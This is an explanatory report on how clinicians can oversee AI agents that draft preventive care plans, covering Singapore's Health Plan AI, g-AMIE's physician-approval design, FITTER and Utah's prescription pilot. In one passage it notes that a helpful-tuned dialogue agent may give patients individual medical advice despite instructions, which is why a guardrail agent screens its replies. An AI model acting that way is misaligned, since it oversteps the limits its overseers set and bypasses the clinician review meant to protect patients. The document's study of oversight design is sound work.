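# Clinical oversight of AI agents in preventive healthcare

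## Preventive care, AI agents and the clinician's part

Preventive care aims to stop a disease, find it early or slow it down, and much of it goes to people who feel well. Examples include an exercise plan that a doctor gives to someone with a desk job and no complaints, and a schedule of cancer screening tests based on a person's age, sex and risk. A statin, which lowers cholesterol, is also preventive care when the person taking it has never had a heart attack or stroke.

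A care plan sets out goals and recommended actions for one person. Singapore has built a national programme, Healthier SG, around such plans. *Safeguarding the bedrock of our healthcare system* describes how residents aged 40 and over can enrol with a clinic, draw up a health plan there and return for yearly check-ins. Detailed plans take time to write. *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* (2026), a paper on automated diet planning, cites a study in which dietitians took an average of 44 minutes to write a three-day meal plan, and notes that the United States has roughly one dietitian or nutritionist for every 4,000 residents. Developers hope AI agents can do much of this work.

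An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, using data, tools and the results of its earlier steps. Researchers differ on which systems qualify. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) counts only systems that plan, keep a memory, use outside tools and correct themselves. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts a system with any one of several such features, such as steps that build on each other or calls to an outside database. Neither definition includes human oversight, which Ardic (2026) calls a safeguard for clinical use rather than a capability of the agent, so someone has to decide where to put it.

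### How an agent drafts a plan

A hypothetical patient, a man of 52, has a desk job, smokes, feels well and injured a knee some years ago. He and his doctor have agreed that he should exercise more. The agent first gathers his age, his health record, step counts from his watch, and his preference for exercising outdoors, alone and before work. The raw data then usually needs some analysis. Xu and colleagues describe a research system that, when a user asks whether he is getting fitter, selects three months of activity data, calculates his average running speed for each week and fits a trend. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes that system, in which one component analyses data, another supplies health knowledge and a third coaches the user towards his goals.

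Next, the agent looks up guidance. A language model alone answers from its training data, so developers connect it to a store of trusted documents, which it searches before it writes. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, FITTER, for survivors of cancer and stroke. Its store holds guidance from bodies such as the American College of Sports Medicine and the American Diabetes Association.

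In FITTER, the system always chooses the type of exercise first, then its frequency, then its intensity and duration, then the weekly total, and finally how quickly the plan gets harder. Each choice depends on the earlier ones. For the 52-year-old man, the plan might be a brisk 30-minute walk on four mornings a week, for a total of 120 minutes, with five minutes added to each walk every two weeks.

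FITTER then uses a program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, to compare the finished plan with a list of precautions for that patient and fix anything that violates one. For a bad knee, a rule might forbid jumping. Li and colleagues ran the system on the records of 400 people, and 394 of the plans (98.5%) followed every safety rule. For five other methods of generating plans with a language model, the rate was between 75.8% and 85.8%. When the team removed parts of FITTER one at a time and tested it on the cancer records, removing this check reduced safety the most.

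The 98.5% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a model judged whether the plans complied and the rules cover only what someone thought to include. Clinicians who read 80 of FITTER's plans endorsed 37 as written, wanted changes to 35 and did not endorse 8. Most of the 43 plans not endorsed as written must have passed the automatic check. The plans were also for people with a median age of about 66 and a history of serious illness, so these rates may not hold for a healthy 52-year-old man.

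The last step is revising the plan. If the man twists his ankle, he tells the agent and it drafts a new plan. The Straits Times' *New AI assistant could help people achieve their Healthier SG health goals* describes this in HealthGuide@Home, the agent that Singapore tested. The doctor sets the goal, and the tool fills in exercises and meals to suit the user's preferences. After a minor injury, it can produce a new plan with exercises that are still suitable.

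A general chatbot asked for an exercise plan can produce a fluent one at once without opening a health record, looking up a guideline or testing the result. A risk calculator does something narrower still. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* adopted a set of equations called PREVENT for decisions about cholesterol treatment. PREVENT uses facts such as age and cholesterol level to estimate the percentage chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and a person then has to decide what to do about that estimate.

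An agent that uses a risk calculator can misuse it by comparing the result with a threshold meant for different equations. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel independent of the American government, recommended in *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) that clinicians prescribe a statin to people aged 40 to 75 who have at least one risk factor, such as smoking, and a ten-year risk of 10% or more. Suppose the equations in use at the time put the man's risk at 11%, so he qualifies. PREVENT's estimates run about 40% to 50% lower than the older ones, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a digital edition of the new guideline, so PREVENT might put his risk at 6%. The new guideline allows for this by classing 5% to under 10% as intermediate risk, and its case for starting treatment begins at 3%. An agent that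 applied the 2022 threshold to the PREVENT estimate would compare 6% with 10% and wrongly omit the statin, even though both the threshold and the equations came from reputable sources.

### Where the clinician can stand

Suppose the man's draft has that fault and also wrongly includes squat jumps, because the agent overlooked the knee injury in his record. A clinician could be involved at any of four points, and which of these faults they could stop depends on the point.

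Clinicians can set limits in advance on the agent's goals, who may use it and what advice it may give, instead of reviewing each plan. Singapore took this approach with the successor to HealthGuide@Home. The Straits Times' *Personalised exercise plans on Healthier SG for 270,000 users through AI* (2026) reports that the new tool is open to generally healthy people aged 40 to 64, writes exercise plans but not diet plans, keeps the intensity within what the user can handle, and advises anyone with chest discomfort or dizziness to see a doctor. Such limits prevent whole classes of error without adding work for each plan, but they cannot prevent errors that fall within them. For example, squat jumps suit many 52-year-old men, but the tool could recommend them to one who should not be using it, because it relies on users to declare conditions that should rule out using it. An agent confined to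 exercise cannot give bad advice about statins, but it also cannot flag that a user may need one.

Sending the user with chest discomfort to a doctor is a simple form of escalation, in which the agent hands a case to a clinician when the case meets a stated condition. Escalation can be frequent. TechTarget reports that an AI system for renewing existing prescriptions, which the company Doctronic is testing in Utah, passed 28% of requests to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Escalation works only for problems that somebody foresaw and that the agent can detect, and the man with the bad knee has no symptom to report until he jumps.

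Under live supervision, a clinician watches the agent's conversation with the patient and can step in. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used this arrangement with AMIE, a Google system that interviewed 100 patients by text before urgent care appointments in Boston. A physician followed every chat on a shared screen and was to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the patient became badly distressed, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked. No physician had to stop a chat. The physician then spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. A supervisor like this could catch the squat jumps if she knew about the knee. The missing statin would be harder to catch, because she would have to notice during the chat that nobody had mentioned it. Live supervision also occupies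 a doctor for the whole of every conversation, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

Prior approval means that a clinician must authorise each plan before the patient sees it. She need not be present while the agent talks to the patient, and when she reviews the plan later, at a time that suits her, the arrangement is called asynchronous oversight. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE built for this. The system takes the patient's history while a second agent screens its replies and removes anything that amounts to personal medical advice. The system then writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them as she sees fit, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient herself. In theory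 this is the strongest of the four positions, because she can find both faults in the man's plan before he acts on it. But approval stops only the faults the reviewer notices, and although the squat jumps are written in the plan, she would have to redo a calculation that looks finished to discover that the statin is missing.

Audit after release means checking all or a sample of the agent's outputs once patients have them. Utah plans to move towards this in stages. Physicians review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and in retrospect for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A co-founder of Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that the company would later sample 10% of cases at random. About three months in, every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation, according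 to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An audit comes too late to protect the man's knee, but it can stop the same mistake from reaching the next thousand people. A small sample can miss the mistake, though. If 10 plans in 1,000 contain the statin error, a random 10% sample has about one chance in three of including none of them.

A health service can combine these approaches. Utah also bars its system from issuing new prescriptions or handling controlled drugs, regardless of who reviews the output.

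### What sets prevention apart

Most of the research on supervising medical agents concerns people who are ill. Prevention differs in ways that matter for oversight, as the man's statin shows. A ten-year risk of 6% means that, of 100 men like him, about 6 will have a heart attack or a stroke in the next decade and 94 will not, whether or not they take a statin. Suppose, for round figures, that a statin prevents a third of those events. Then 2 men in 100 benefit over ten years, the other 98 take a pill every day without that benefit, and nobody will ever know which 2 benefited. Across a country, statins would help a great many people this way, but the benefit any one person can expect is small and a long way off.

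Preventive care leaves little room for harm. A patient in pain may accept a risky treatment because the alternative is worse, but the 52-year-old man feels fine, and a plan that damages his knee would leave him worse off than no plan.

The delay before preventive care shows results also hides mistakes. Brodeur and colleagues could read patients' charts eight weeks after their appointments and compare AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the doctors' final diagnoses (the right one was on the list in 90% of cases). A plan whose benefits take ten years to appear can't be checked this way. If the agent leaves out the statin, most likely nothing will happen. If the man does have a heart attack at 60, people will blame bad luck or his smoking, and no one will go back to a plan from eight years earlier to see what it lacked. A preventive agent can therefore give poor advice for a long time without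 a reported incident.

### What a study can establish

Studies of these systems often refer to feasibility, safety, efficacy and effectiveness, and readers often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Feasibility is whether a system can be used at all, including whether people sign up, finish, and fit it into a working clinic. Recruitment in a feasibility study by Brodeur and colleagues was slow enough that they doubled the payment to patients from 25 to 50 dollars. Safety concerns how often a system harms people, and how badly. Efficacy is whether it brings the intended benefit under favourable, controlled conditions, and effectiveness is whether it does so in ordinary use. An exercise plan can have efficacy but almost no effectiveness if the people who follow it get fitter but hardly anyone follows it.

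A pilot study is a small test of whether a system, or a larger trial of it, is workable, and it usually has too few participants to measure rare harms or health benefits. Singapore's pilot, *Personalised health plan development using agentic AI* (2026), collected ratings from 20 residents and 7 clinicians. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to receive an intervention or not, so later differences between the groups are unlikely to come from who was in them. Randomising alone does not show whether an intervention improves health. Vedadi and colleagues randomised their comparison, but the patients were actors, so it could not show whether disease was prevented. Most of the 43 studies that Njei and colleagues reviewed took place in simulations or laboratories, and few measured safety or patient outcomes.

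The people who must decide how to supervise preventive agents have little outcome evidence, and they already disagree about whether a preventive plan is medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues count a lifestyle change tailored to one patient as medical advice, which their system must withhold until a physician signs it. Singapore's tool sends tailored exercise plans straight to the user's phone. There are three views on whether a clinician must judge each plan before the patient acts on it. One is that a clinician must always do so. Another is that clinicians need only set the patient's goal and the limits of what the agent may suggest. The third is that clinicians should review each case only until audits give good grounds to stop.

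## The case for clinician approval of every plan

Medicine already requires a licence to tell a particular patient what is wrong with her or what to do about it. Requiring a clinician to approve every plan extends that rule to software. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) states that licensed professionals must review and approve an individual diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient receives it. Under this view, an agent may ask questions, look up information and write drafts, but it may not advise patients.

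Vedadi and colleagues, who give the most detailed version of this view, require clinician approval for what they call individualised medical advice. This includes any diagnosis based on an interpretation of the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and any recommendation of a drug, test, referral or lifestyle change fitted to the patient's needs and health goals. The plan of four brisk walks a week for the 52-year-old man with the bad knee therefore needs approval, however harmless it looks, while a leaflet telling adults to walk more does not.

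Supporters also point out that physicians already answer for work they don't do themselves. In the United States, many nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who can diagnose and treat a wide range of conditions, work under a physician. Some clinics require the physician to co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals they propose. Vedadi and colleagues extend this requirement to all individual advice an agent drafts.

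However, some nurse practitioners practise with no physician involved. Others have a written agreement with a physician that fixes what they may do, sometimes with audits of their prescriptions or charts. Neither arrangement requires a physician to sign each decision, so the same precedent could support setting limits in advance or auditing plans after release. The better argument for treating an agent more strictly is that a nurse practitioner holds her own licence, which a board can take away, while an agent has none. If that is why a physician must sign, an agent with a better record of accuracy would still need the signature.

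Much of the case rests on accountability, the duty to explain and answer for a decision, which is separate from legal liability. If an AI agent's exercise plan includes squat jumps and the patient's knee gives way, he can ask the physician who approved the exercise why she did so. If clinicians had only set general limits for the agent, he could ask who chose the limits, but nobody would have decided that squat jumps suited him.

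Professional bodies take a similar position in more general terms. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians of an article in the medical journal JAMA, notes that the American Medical Association favours the term "augmented intelligence". The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it. Both positions keep a physician in charge, but neither requires her to approve every plan. A doctor who sets a patient's exercise goal and lets software choose the exercises could claim to satisfy both.

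### What patients say they want

Supporters of prior approval can also cite public opinion. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports two surveys by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, one of 5,330 American adults and one of 1,007 clinicians. Among the adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, and only 9% would want AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review. For medication decisions, 49% were comfortable if a doctor could override the AI and 11% if no doctor was involved. Doctors underestimated their patients' acceptance of AI, as only 36% thought most of their patients would accept AI decisions that a doctor could override.

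But a doctor may be able to override a decision without having to approve it first. If a patient receives a plan on Monday and her doctor can change it on Friday, the patient may already have followed it for four days. The 56% could therefore support audits after release almost as well as prior approval.

For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether they were open to AI doing each of eight tasks alone, open to it with a final human review, or not open to it. For making a diagnosis, 3% accepted AI alone, 47% accepted it with a final review and 41% rejected it. For ordering prescription refills, 17% accepted AI alone and 53% accepted it with a final review. People seem more willing to accept AI alone when less is at stake. The eight tasks did not include writing an exercise plan for a healthy person, which may be closer to ordering a refill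 than to making a diagnosis.

It is also unclear which way opinion is moving. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes patients as growing more comfortable with AI decisions, based on the Gallup figures. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which the share of people open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%. In the same poll, 51% said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. Many people who say they want a doctor's review evidently don't always wait for one, and a service that makes them wait may lose some of them to a general chatbot.

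### How g-AMIE works

The most detailed attempt to build an agent around prior approval is guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's AMIE. In one test case, an actor playing Amy Zhang, aged 47, types that she has a burning feeling in her stomach that gets worse after meals, and that she has vomited twice in the past week.

A dialogue agent runs the conversation in three phases. It first asks Zhang about her symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family history and habits. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what it has learned and uses the summary to decide whether to keep asking. Once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a turn limit, it asks questions that could tell those diagnoses apart and revises the list as she answers. Finally, it reads its summary back to her, asks whether it has missed anything, takes her questions and explains that a doctor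 will review the conversation. In this last phase, Zhang mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding that the agent had not asked about.

She then asked whether it could be cancer. The agent replied that it could not give a diagnosis and that a doctor would assess her case. A second agent, the guardrail agent, screens each reply and has up to three attempts to rewrite one that contains individual advice. The developers added it because worried patients press for answers, and a dialogue agent tuned to be helpful may give them even when instructed not to.

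The guardrail agent's instructions include the definition of individualised advice and some examples, but people can still disagree about what the definition covers. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of the turns. The model behind the guardrail matched about 96% of the final labels, which were drawn from the two students who agreed most. In one test conversation, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Vedadi and colleagues treat this as a borderline case, and similar remarks are very common in conversations about prevention.

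After the conversation, a third agent writes a structured note in a format that doctors already use. The note begins with what the patient reported, followed by any measurements and test results. The agent uses these to write an assessment, which lists possible diagnoses with reasons, and a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up. Finally, it turns the note into a plain-language message to the patient.

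The physician reviews the case on a screen that the researchers designed with help from ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. If she thinks there is too little information to support even an edited message, she asks for a follow-up consultation instead.

g-AMIE's draft plan for Zhang called for an urgent camera examination of her stomach. The reviewing physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned before the appointment, and sent it. The message also advised Zhang to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol. It did not tell her to avoid ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers, although she had told the agent she took it for headaches. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant who wrote a plan for the same character did rule out that class of painkiller. To catch the omission,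 the reviewer would have had to notice the mention of ibuprofen in a long transcript and realize that the plan did not address it.

### What the test found

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 written scenarios. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician associate, the British equivalent of a physician assistant, to handle independently, and the other half did not. An actor played each scenario by text three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants had to follow g-AMIE's rules, so they took the history without giving individual advice, then wrote a note and a draft message.

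Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the drafts as if they were responsible for the outcome. A further 19 rated the results. The researchers did not tell the actors, reviewers or raters who had taken the history, although some of them may have guessed from the length of g-AMIE's notes.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
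|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice while taking the history | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Named the correct diagnosis as most likely | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters favourable about overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs on each scenario's checklist, covering 64% of them against 40% and 52% for the two human groups. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every item on such a list, so a score well below 100% is no great fault.

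The system's plans were much weaker than its diagnoses. When a language model compared them with the answer key, they covered 38.5% of the recommended next steps, only slightly more than the human groups' 33% and 34%. Physicians who rated the plans also found treatments missing in many scenarios. In prevention there is often nothing to diagnose and the plan is the only output, so the 38.5% is a better guide to how such a system might perform than the 81.7% for diagnosis.

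Across all three groups, the reviewers thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically important edit. They thought g-AMIE's plan needed one in half of the scenarios. Yet the edits did little to improve g-AMIE's work. Its diagnoses got better after review in about 4 of the 60 scenarios, got worse in 13 and stayed about the same in the other 43. Review helped the human groups more, improving diagnoses in 20% of scenarios for the early-career physicians and about 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The edits to g-AMIE's plans improved the advice on follow-up but tended to make the choice of tests worse.

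Raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. They considered the decision appropriate even less often for the two human groups, in 40% and 28.3% of cases.

There are several possible explanations. A good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers had no training in the task. Some wrote for the patient and others for billing or the next doctor, so a rater could mark down an edit that served its purpose. Many edits also removed invented details or added safety warnings, which the rating scales may not have measured. g-AMIE got details wrong about as often as the humans misremembered them. In one case it overlooked a pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder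 less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected errors of this sort, which counts in favour of review.

Even so, the study is better evidence for g-AMIE's drafting than for the physicians' review of the drafts, since the reviewed cases scored well mainly because the drafts were good. epocrates raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. The 13 diagnoses that got worse are consistent with that, though 60 scenarios are too few to settle it. Trials of automation bias test more directly whether reviewers catch errors. On this evidence, accountability is a stronger argument than accuracy for having a physician approve every plan.

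The comparison with clinicians is also less fair than it looks in the table. Physicians usually ask questions and give advice in the same conversation, and medical schools teach them to form and test a diagnosis as they go. In this study they had to withhold advice and type everything, without training for either. Stutz and Harris say the set-up probably underestimates clinicians considerably, and that nobody should conclude g-AMIE is superior to them. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done better than the physicians partly because they had more experience, a median of 8 and 6 years respectively, against 4.5 for the physicians.

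The actors played scripted conditions with known answers, and a single rater judged whether each conversation contained advice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors. In the Boston study of AMIE with real patients, a physician watched live, so it did not test approval after the conversation either.

### A preventive example

*PATHFinder Agent for Tailored Prenatal Care* (Balloli, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) applies clinician approval to a preventive service. American prenatal care has traditionally meant 12 to 14 in-person visits, whatever the patient's circumstances. New guidance from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, known as PATH, encourages clinicians to vary the number of visits, hold some of them remotely, and help with problems such as housing or transport. Writing these tailored plans takes more work than giving every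 patient the same schedule.

With PATHFinder, the patient first fills in a standard form about her health, pregnancy and social circumstances. The agent then asks follow-up questions, mostly through buttons and checkboxes to save her typing. It can calculate the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, search a Michigan directory of community services, or refer a question to a clinician. It uses her answers to draft a summary for her, another for the clinician, a schedule of visits and a list of local services. The patient reads the draft and can clarify points before a clinician edits or approves the plan.

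It matters whether patients see a plan before or after a clinician approves it. Under the definition that g-AMIE follows, a schedule of visits fitted to one woman's pregnancy is individual advice. g-AMIE's patients see such advice only after a physician has signed off on it, while PATHFinder's patients see a draft before the clinician approves it. This is useful because a patient can spot a mistake about her own life that no clinician would notice. But if the draft leaves out a test she needs, she may already have been reassured by the time the clinician corrects it.

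The team tested PATHFinder only on synthetic patients. For each profile, experts wrote a marking scheme covering how often the woman should be seen, which services she needed, when she should have growth scans and tests of the baby's wellbeing, and whether her visits should be in person. A language model then scored the recommendations of four models. The best, GPT-5.2, averaged 77.6%, and the weakest, GPT-4o, averaged 57.25%. Newer models may do better. All four scored highest on visit frequency and lowest on tests of the baby's wellbeing and other services.

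Balloli and colleagues conclude that systems like theirs need robust oversight by both people and software. The scores show that the drafts need checking. But no clinician reviewed a plan as part of the scoring, so it is unknown how many of the missing tests a reviewer would have restored.

### Whether clinicians can keep up

The main practical objection is that approval can't keep pace with demand. Developers build these agents because clinicians are scarce, and the scarcity remains if a clinician has to approve every plan. The problem is worst under live supervision. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat assistant from the French company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. They argue that such arrangements can grow only as fast as the supply of clinicians.

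Their answer is asynchronous oversight, with the agent taking the history. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study. If a consultation took 20 minutes, the review would take 12, and a physician could cover about two-thirds more patients in the same hours. K Health, an American online clinic, already divides the work similarly. Its chatbot interviews patients and suggests treatments, and licensed clinicians review the transcripts and deal with the patients themselves.

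The 40% time saving eases the shortage of clinicians but does not remove it. The figure comes from comparing two separate studies, both of which used typed consultations, which may take longer than spoken ones. g-AMIE's long notes also took slightly longer to review than those of the human groups. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding, and they wanted options beyond sending a message or asking for a follow-up, such as phoning the patient, booking a test or calling an ambulance. Shorter notes and some training might reduce the time further.

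Review is less likely to save clinicians time in preventive care. For a patient with stomach pain, a 12-minute review replaces a consultation. A healthy man who wants to exercise more would often have had no appointment otherwise, so reviewing his plan adds to the clinic's work. *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026) describes Google's move from single diagnostic conversations to managing a condition across many appointments. A preventive agent might revise its advice even more often, after every sprained ankle or missed week of exercise, and under prior approval a clinician would have to sign off each revision. In a programme the size of Singapore's, even very short reviews would take up a great deal of clinicians' time.

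Supporters can be flexible about who approves a plan, since their principle requires a licensed professional but not necessarily a physician. A dietitian could approve a diet plan, and a nurse could approve a schedule of routine tests. Supporters could also accept that requiring approval limits the number of plans, and argue that a health service should issue no more than its clinicians can answer for. People like the 52-year-old man would then have to wait for permission to follow a plan of brisk walks.

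## The case for letting the doctor set goals and the agent fill in the plan

When a doctor and a healthy 52-year-old man agree that he should walk for 120 minutes a week, that goal is arguably the only part of his plan that takes medical training to decide. Which days he walks, and whether he goes to a park or a shopping centre, depend on his schedule and tastes. Supporters of setting limits in advance conclude that the doctor should choose the goal, clinicians should decide once what the agent may suggest to any patient, and the agent should then fill in the details without asking the doctor again.

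Supporters first argue that the stakes are low. A wrong dose can poison a patient, but most bad exercise plans fail because people ignore them. Healthy adults also take exercise advice from gym trainers, relatives and online videos without a doctor's approval. Without the agent, the man would probably get only a sentence or two of advice from his doctor and work out the rest himself.

Doctors also have little time to write or check such detail. According to the editorial *Healthier SG* (2023), private general practitioners (GPs) provide about 80% of primary care in Singapore, and many lack the resources to manage complex cases. Government clinics have those resources but are often too crowded. *Personalised health plan development using agentic AI*, the paper by Goh, Sancenon and colleagues on Singapore's pilot, presents agents as a way to offer preventive guidance despite the staff shortages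 that come with an ageing population.

By a rough estimate, approving every plan could take each clinic a working day a week, spent on people who are well. Singapore's current tool is open to about 270,000 people, and the national programme has about 1,100 clinics, so the average clinic has around 245 eligible patients. If a doctor spent two minutes on each patient's plan, approving them all would take about eight hours. Each plan covers seven days, so the doctor would have to repeat this every week if everyone kept asking for a new one. If only a tenth of them did, it would take about 50 minutes a week. Saving doctors' time is therefore a much stronger reason to let the agent fill in the plan when many people use the tool than when few do.

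A doctor also can't notice much in a two-minute review. A rule that bars jumping for anyone with a knee injury works as well on the two-hundredth plan of the day as on the first, and clinicians can debate and test it before anyone uses the tool. But a badly written rule can endanger more people than a careless doctor, because it repeats the same mistake for everyone it covers, not just one doctor's patients.

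### Healthier SG and the doctor's goal

Singapore launched Healthier SG in July 2023 to shift effort from treating disease to preventing it. Residents who enrol choose a private GP or a government polyclinic, and the government pays for the first consultation. This consultation must be in person with a doctor, according to Primary Care Pages, an official website for GPs.

The site's checklist for the visit covers past and current illnesses, medicines, operations, smoking, diet and exercise. The doctor also asks about diseases in the family, including any sudden deaths, and measures height, weight, waist and blood pressure. She recommends any screening tests and vaccinations that are due. She and the patient then agree on goals using a template in the clinic's software, and she can add comments in a free-text box. The patient can read the resulting Health Plan on HealthHub, the national health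 app and website. In an example from The Straits Times, a doctor recommends no more than 10 teaspoons of sugar a day and 100 minutes of low-intensity aerobic exercise three days a week.

For people without a chronic condition, the doctor can hold the yearly check-in by phone or video, as long as she sees them in person once every three years. By May 2026, over 1.4 million residents (59% of those eligible) had enrolled in Healthier SG, and 83% of those enrolled had completed a first Health Plan, according to the Ministry of Health's *ONE-TIME 1,500 HEALTHIER SG HEALTHPOINTS BENEFIT TO ENCOURAGE REGULAR HEALTH PLAN CHECK-INS* (2026). Only 66% of those due for a check-in in 2025 attended one, and the ministry now offers a one-time reward worth 10 Singapore dollars for attending in person. If the doctor uses her medical judgement only to set the goal, a missed check-in leaves the agent working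 from an old judgement.

### From HealthGuide@Home to Health Plan AI

HealthGuide@Home was the first attempt to build an agent on top of these goals. Goh and colleagues describe a digital assistant that wrote and revised plans as the user interacted with it, using a multi-agent framework, in which several agents share a job. A user with the exercise goal above could choose how many days to exercise, whether indoors or outdoors, and whether alone or with a group. For the sugar limit, the assistant could suggest meals to cook or to order when eating out, and adapt a recipe to the user's preferred ingredients, calories or salt.

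The assistant drew its exercises from MOVE IT, a website of the government's Health Promotion Board, and could suggest community activities such as kayaking or pickleball. It took account of official advice on diabetes and high blood pressure. It answered only questions about diet and exercise and referred medical ones to a healthcare professional. Synapxe, the health ministry's technology agency, called it a self-help tool that would not replace the consultation. Participants in the pilot generally liked it.

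HealthGuide@Home's successor, Health Plan AI, is a refined version with a narrower scope. Its trial runs from 27 July 2026 to 27 January 2027. It does not write diet plans, although it may later, and it excludes anyone with a chronic condition, so for now it does not use HealthGuide@Home's advice for people with diabetes. The Straits Times calculates that about a quarter of the people with a Health Plan can use it.

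Suppose the 52-year-old man lives in Singapore and qualifies. He enters his height, weight, current activity level and any injuries, and chooses where, when and how he would like to exercise. The tool combines these with his age, sex and Health Plan to produce a seven-day plan, which can include exercises to do alone, classes run by public bodies and a recommended number of sessions a week. Some exercises come with a video and a note on the muscles they work. He can also read a short explanation of the factors the tool used.

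According to HealthHub, enrollees who can't use Health Plan AI still receive suggested exercises if their Health Plan contains an exercise goal. Singapore was therefore already giving people exercise suggestions without asking a doctor to write them. Health Plan AI adds tailoring, which is the part that advocates of prior approval want a clinician to check.

### How much depends on the user

The agencies have set more limits than the launch coverage mentioned. HealthHub's official Q&A, *Health Plan AI*, describes several, and the table shows what each limit relies on.

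| Limit | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Exercise plans only, no diet plans | The tool's design |
| Exercises from official content, in line with national activity guidelines | The tool's design |
| Aged 40 to 64, with an existing Health Plan | Programme records |
| No chronic condition | A past diagnosis, and the user's declaration |
| Body mass index of at least 18.5 and below 32.5 | The height and weight that the user enters |
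| One-time declaration of readiness for physical activity | The user's answers |
| Advice to see a doctor about chest discomfort, dizziness, fainting or shortness of breath | The user's answers |
| No exercise harder than the user can handle | Mainly the activity level that the user states |
| No plan if the tool detects a safety concern | The Health Plan, and any injuries or mobility problems that the user enters |

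The limits on content are the most dependable, because a user can't bypass them by mistake. If the official collection contains no dangerous exercises and the tool uses only that collection, no answer the user gives can put a dangerous exercise in his plan. However, an exercise that is safe for most people may still be wrong for him.

Most of the limits meant to catch that problem depend on what he enters. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and for someone 1.70 metres tall the upper limit is about 94 kilograms. A man of that height who weighs 95 kilograms but enters 93, because he misremembers or wants to seem lighter, still gets a plan. Activity level is even easier to get wrong. HealthHub sensibly explains that people who have not been exercising regularly start with light exercise, but someone who played football until last year may not count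 himself among them.

The safety check has a further weakness. When the tool refuses to write a plan, HealthHub advises the user to make sure his entries are accurate and try again, and to consult a doctor if the message returns. This helps someone who ticked the wrong box. But the man with the bad knee could infer that his entry about the knee may be blocking the plan, and he might remove it, reasoning that the injury was years ago.

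The doctor's recommendations can also trigger a refusal, which is an advantage over relying on the patient alone. But it is unclear from the official answers whether the tool reads her free-text comments, which might include a warning about his knee, or whether every plan starts from a goal she set. According to HealthHub, the tool uses the exercise goals "if any" in the Health Plan, and the eligibility rules on the site require a Health Plan but don't mention an exercise goal. A man whose doctor discussed only smoking and screening might therefore get an exercise plan without her having set an exercise goal. If so, the agent would be choosing the goal as well as the details, and the case for letting it fill in the details doesn't justify that. Requiring a goal before the tool writes anything would close this gap with little downside.

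### What the doctor sees

According to HealthHub, Health Plan AI does not send its plans to users' doctors, at least during the trial, but users can show their doctors the plans on their own phones. HealthHub also says that when a doctor changes a user's goals or health information at a check-in, the tool prompts the user to generate a new plan.

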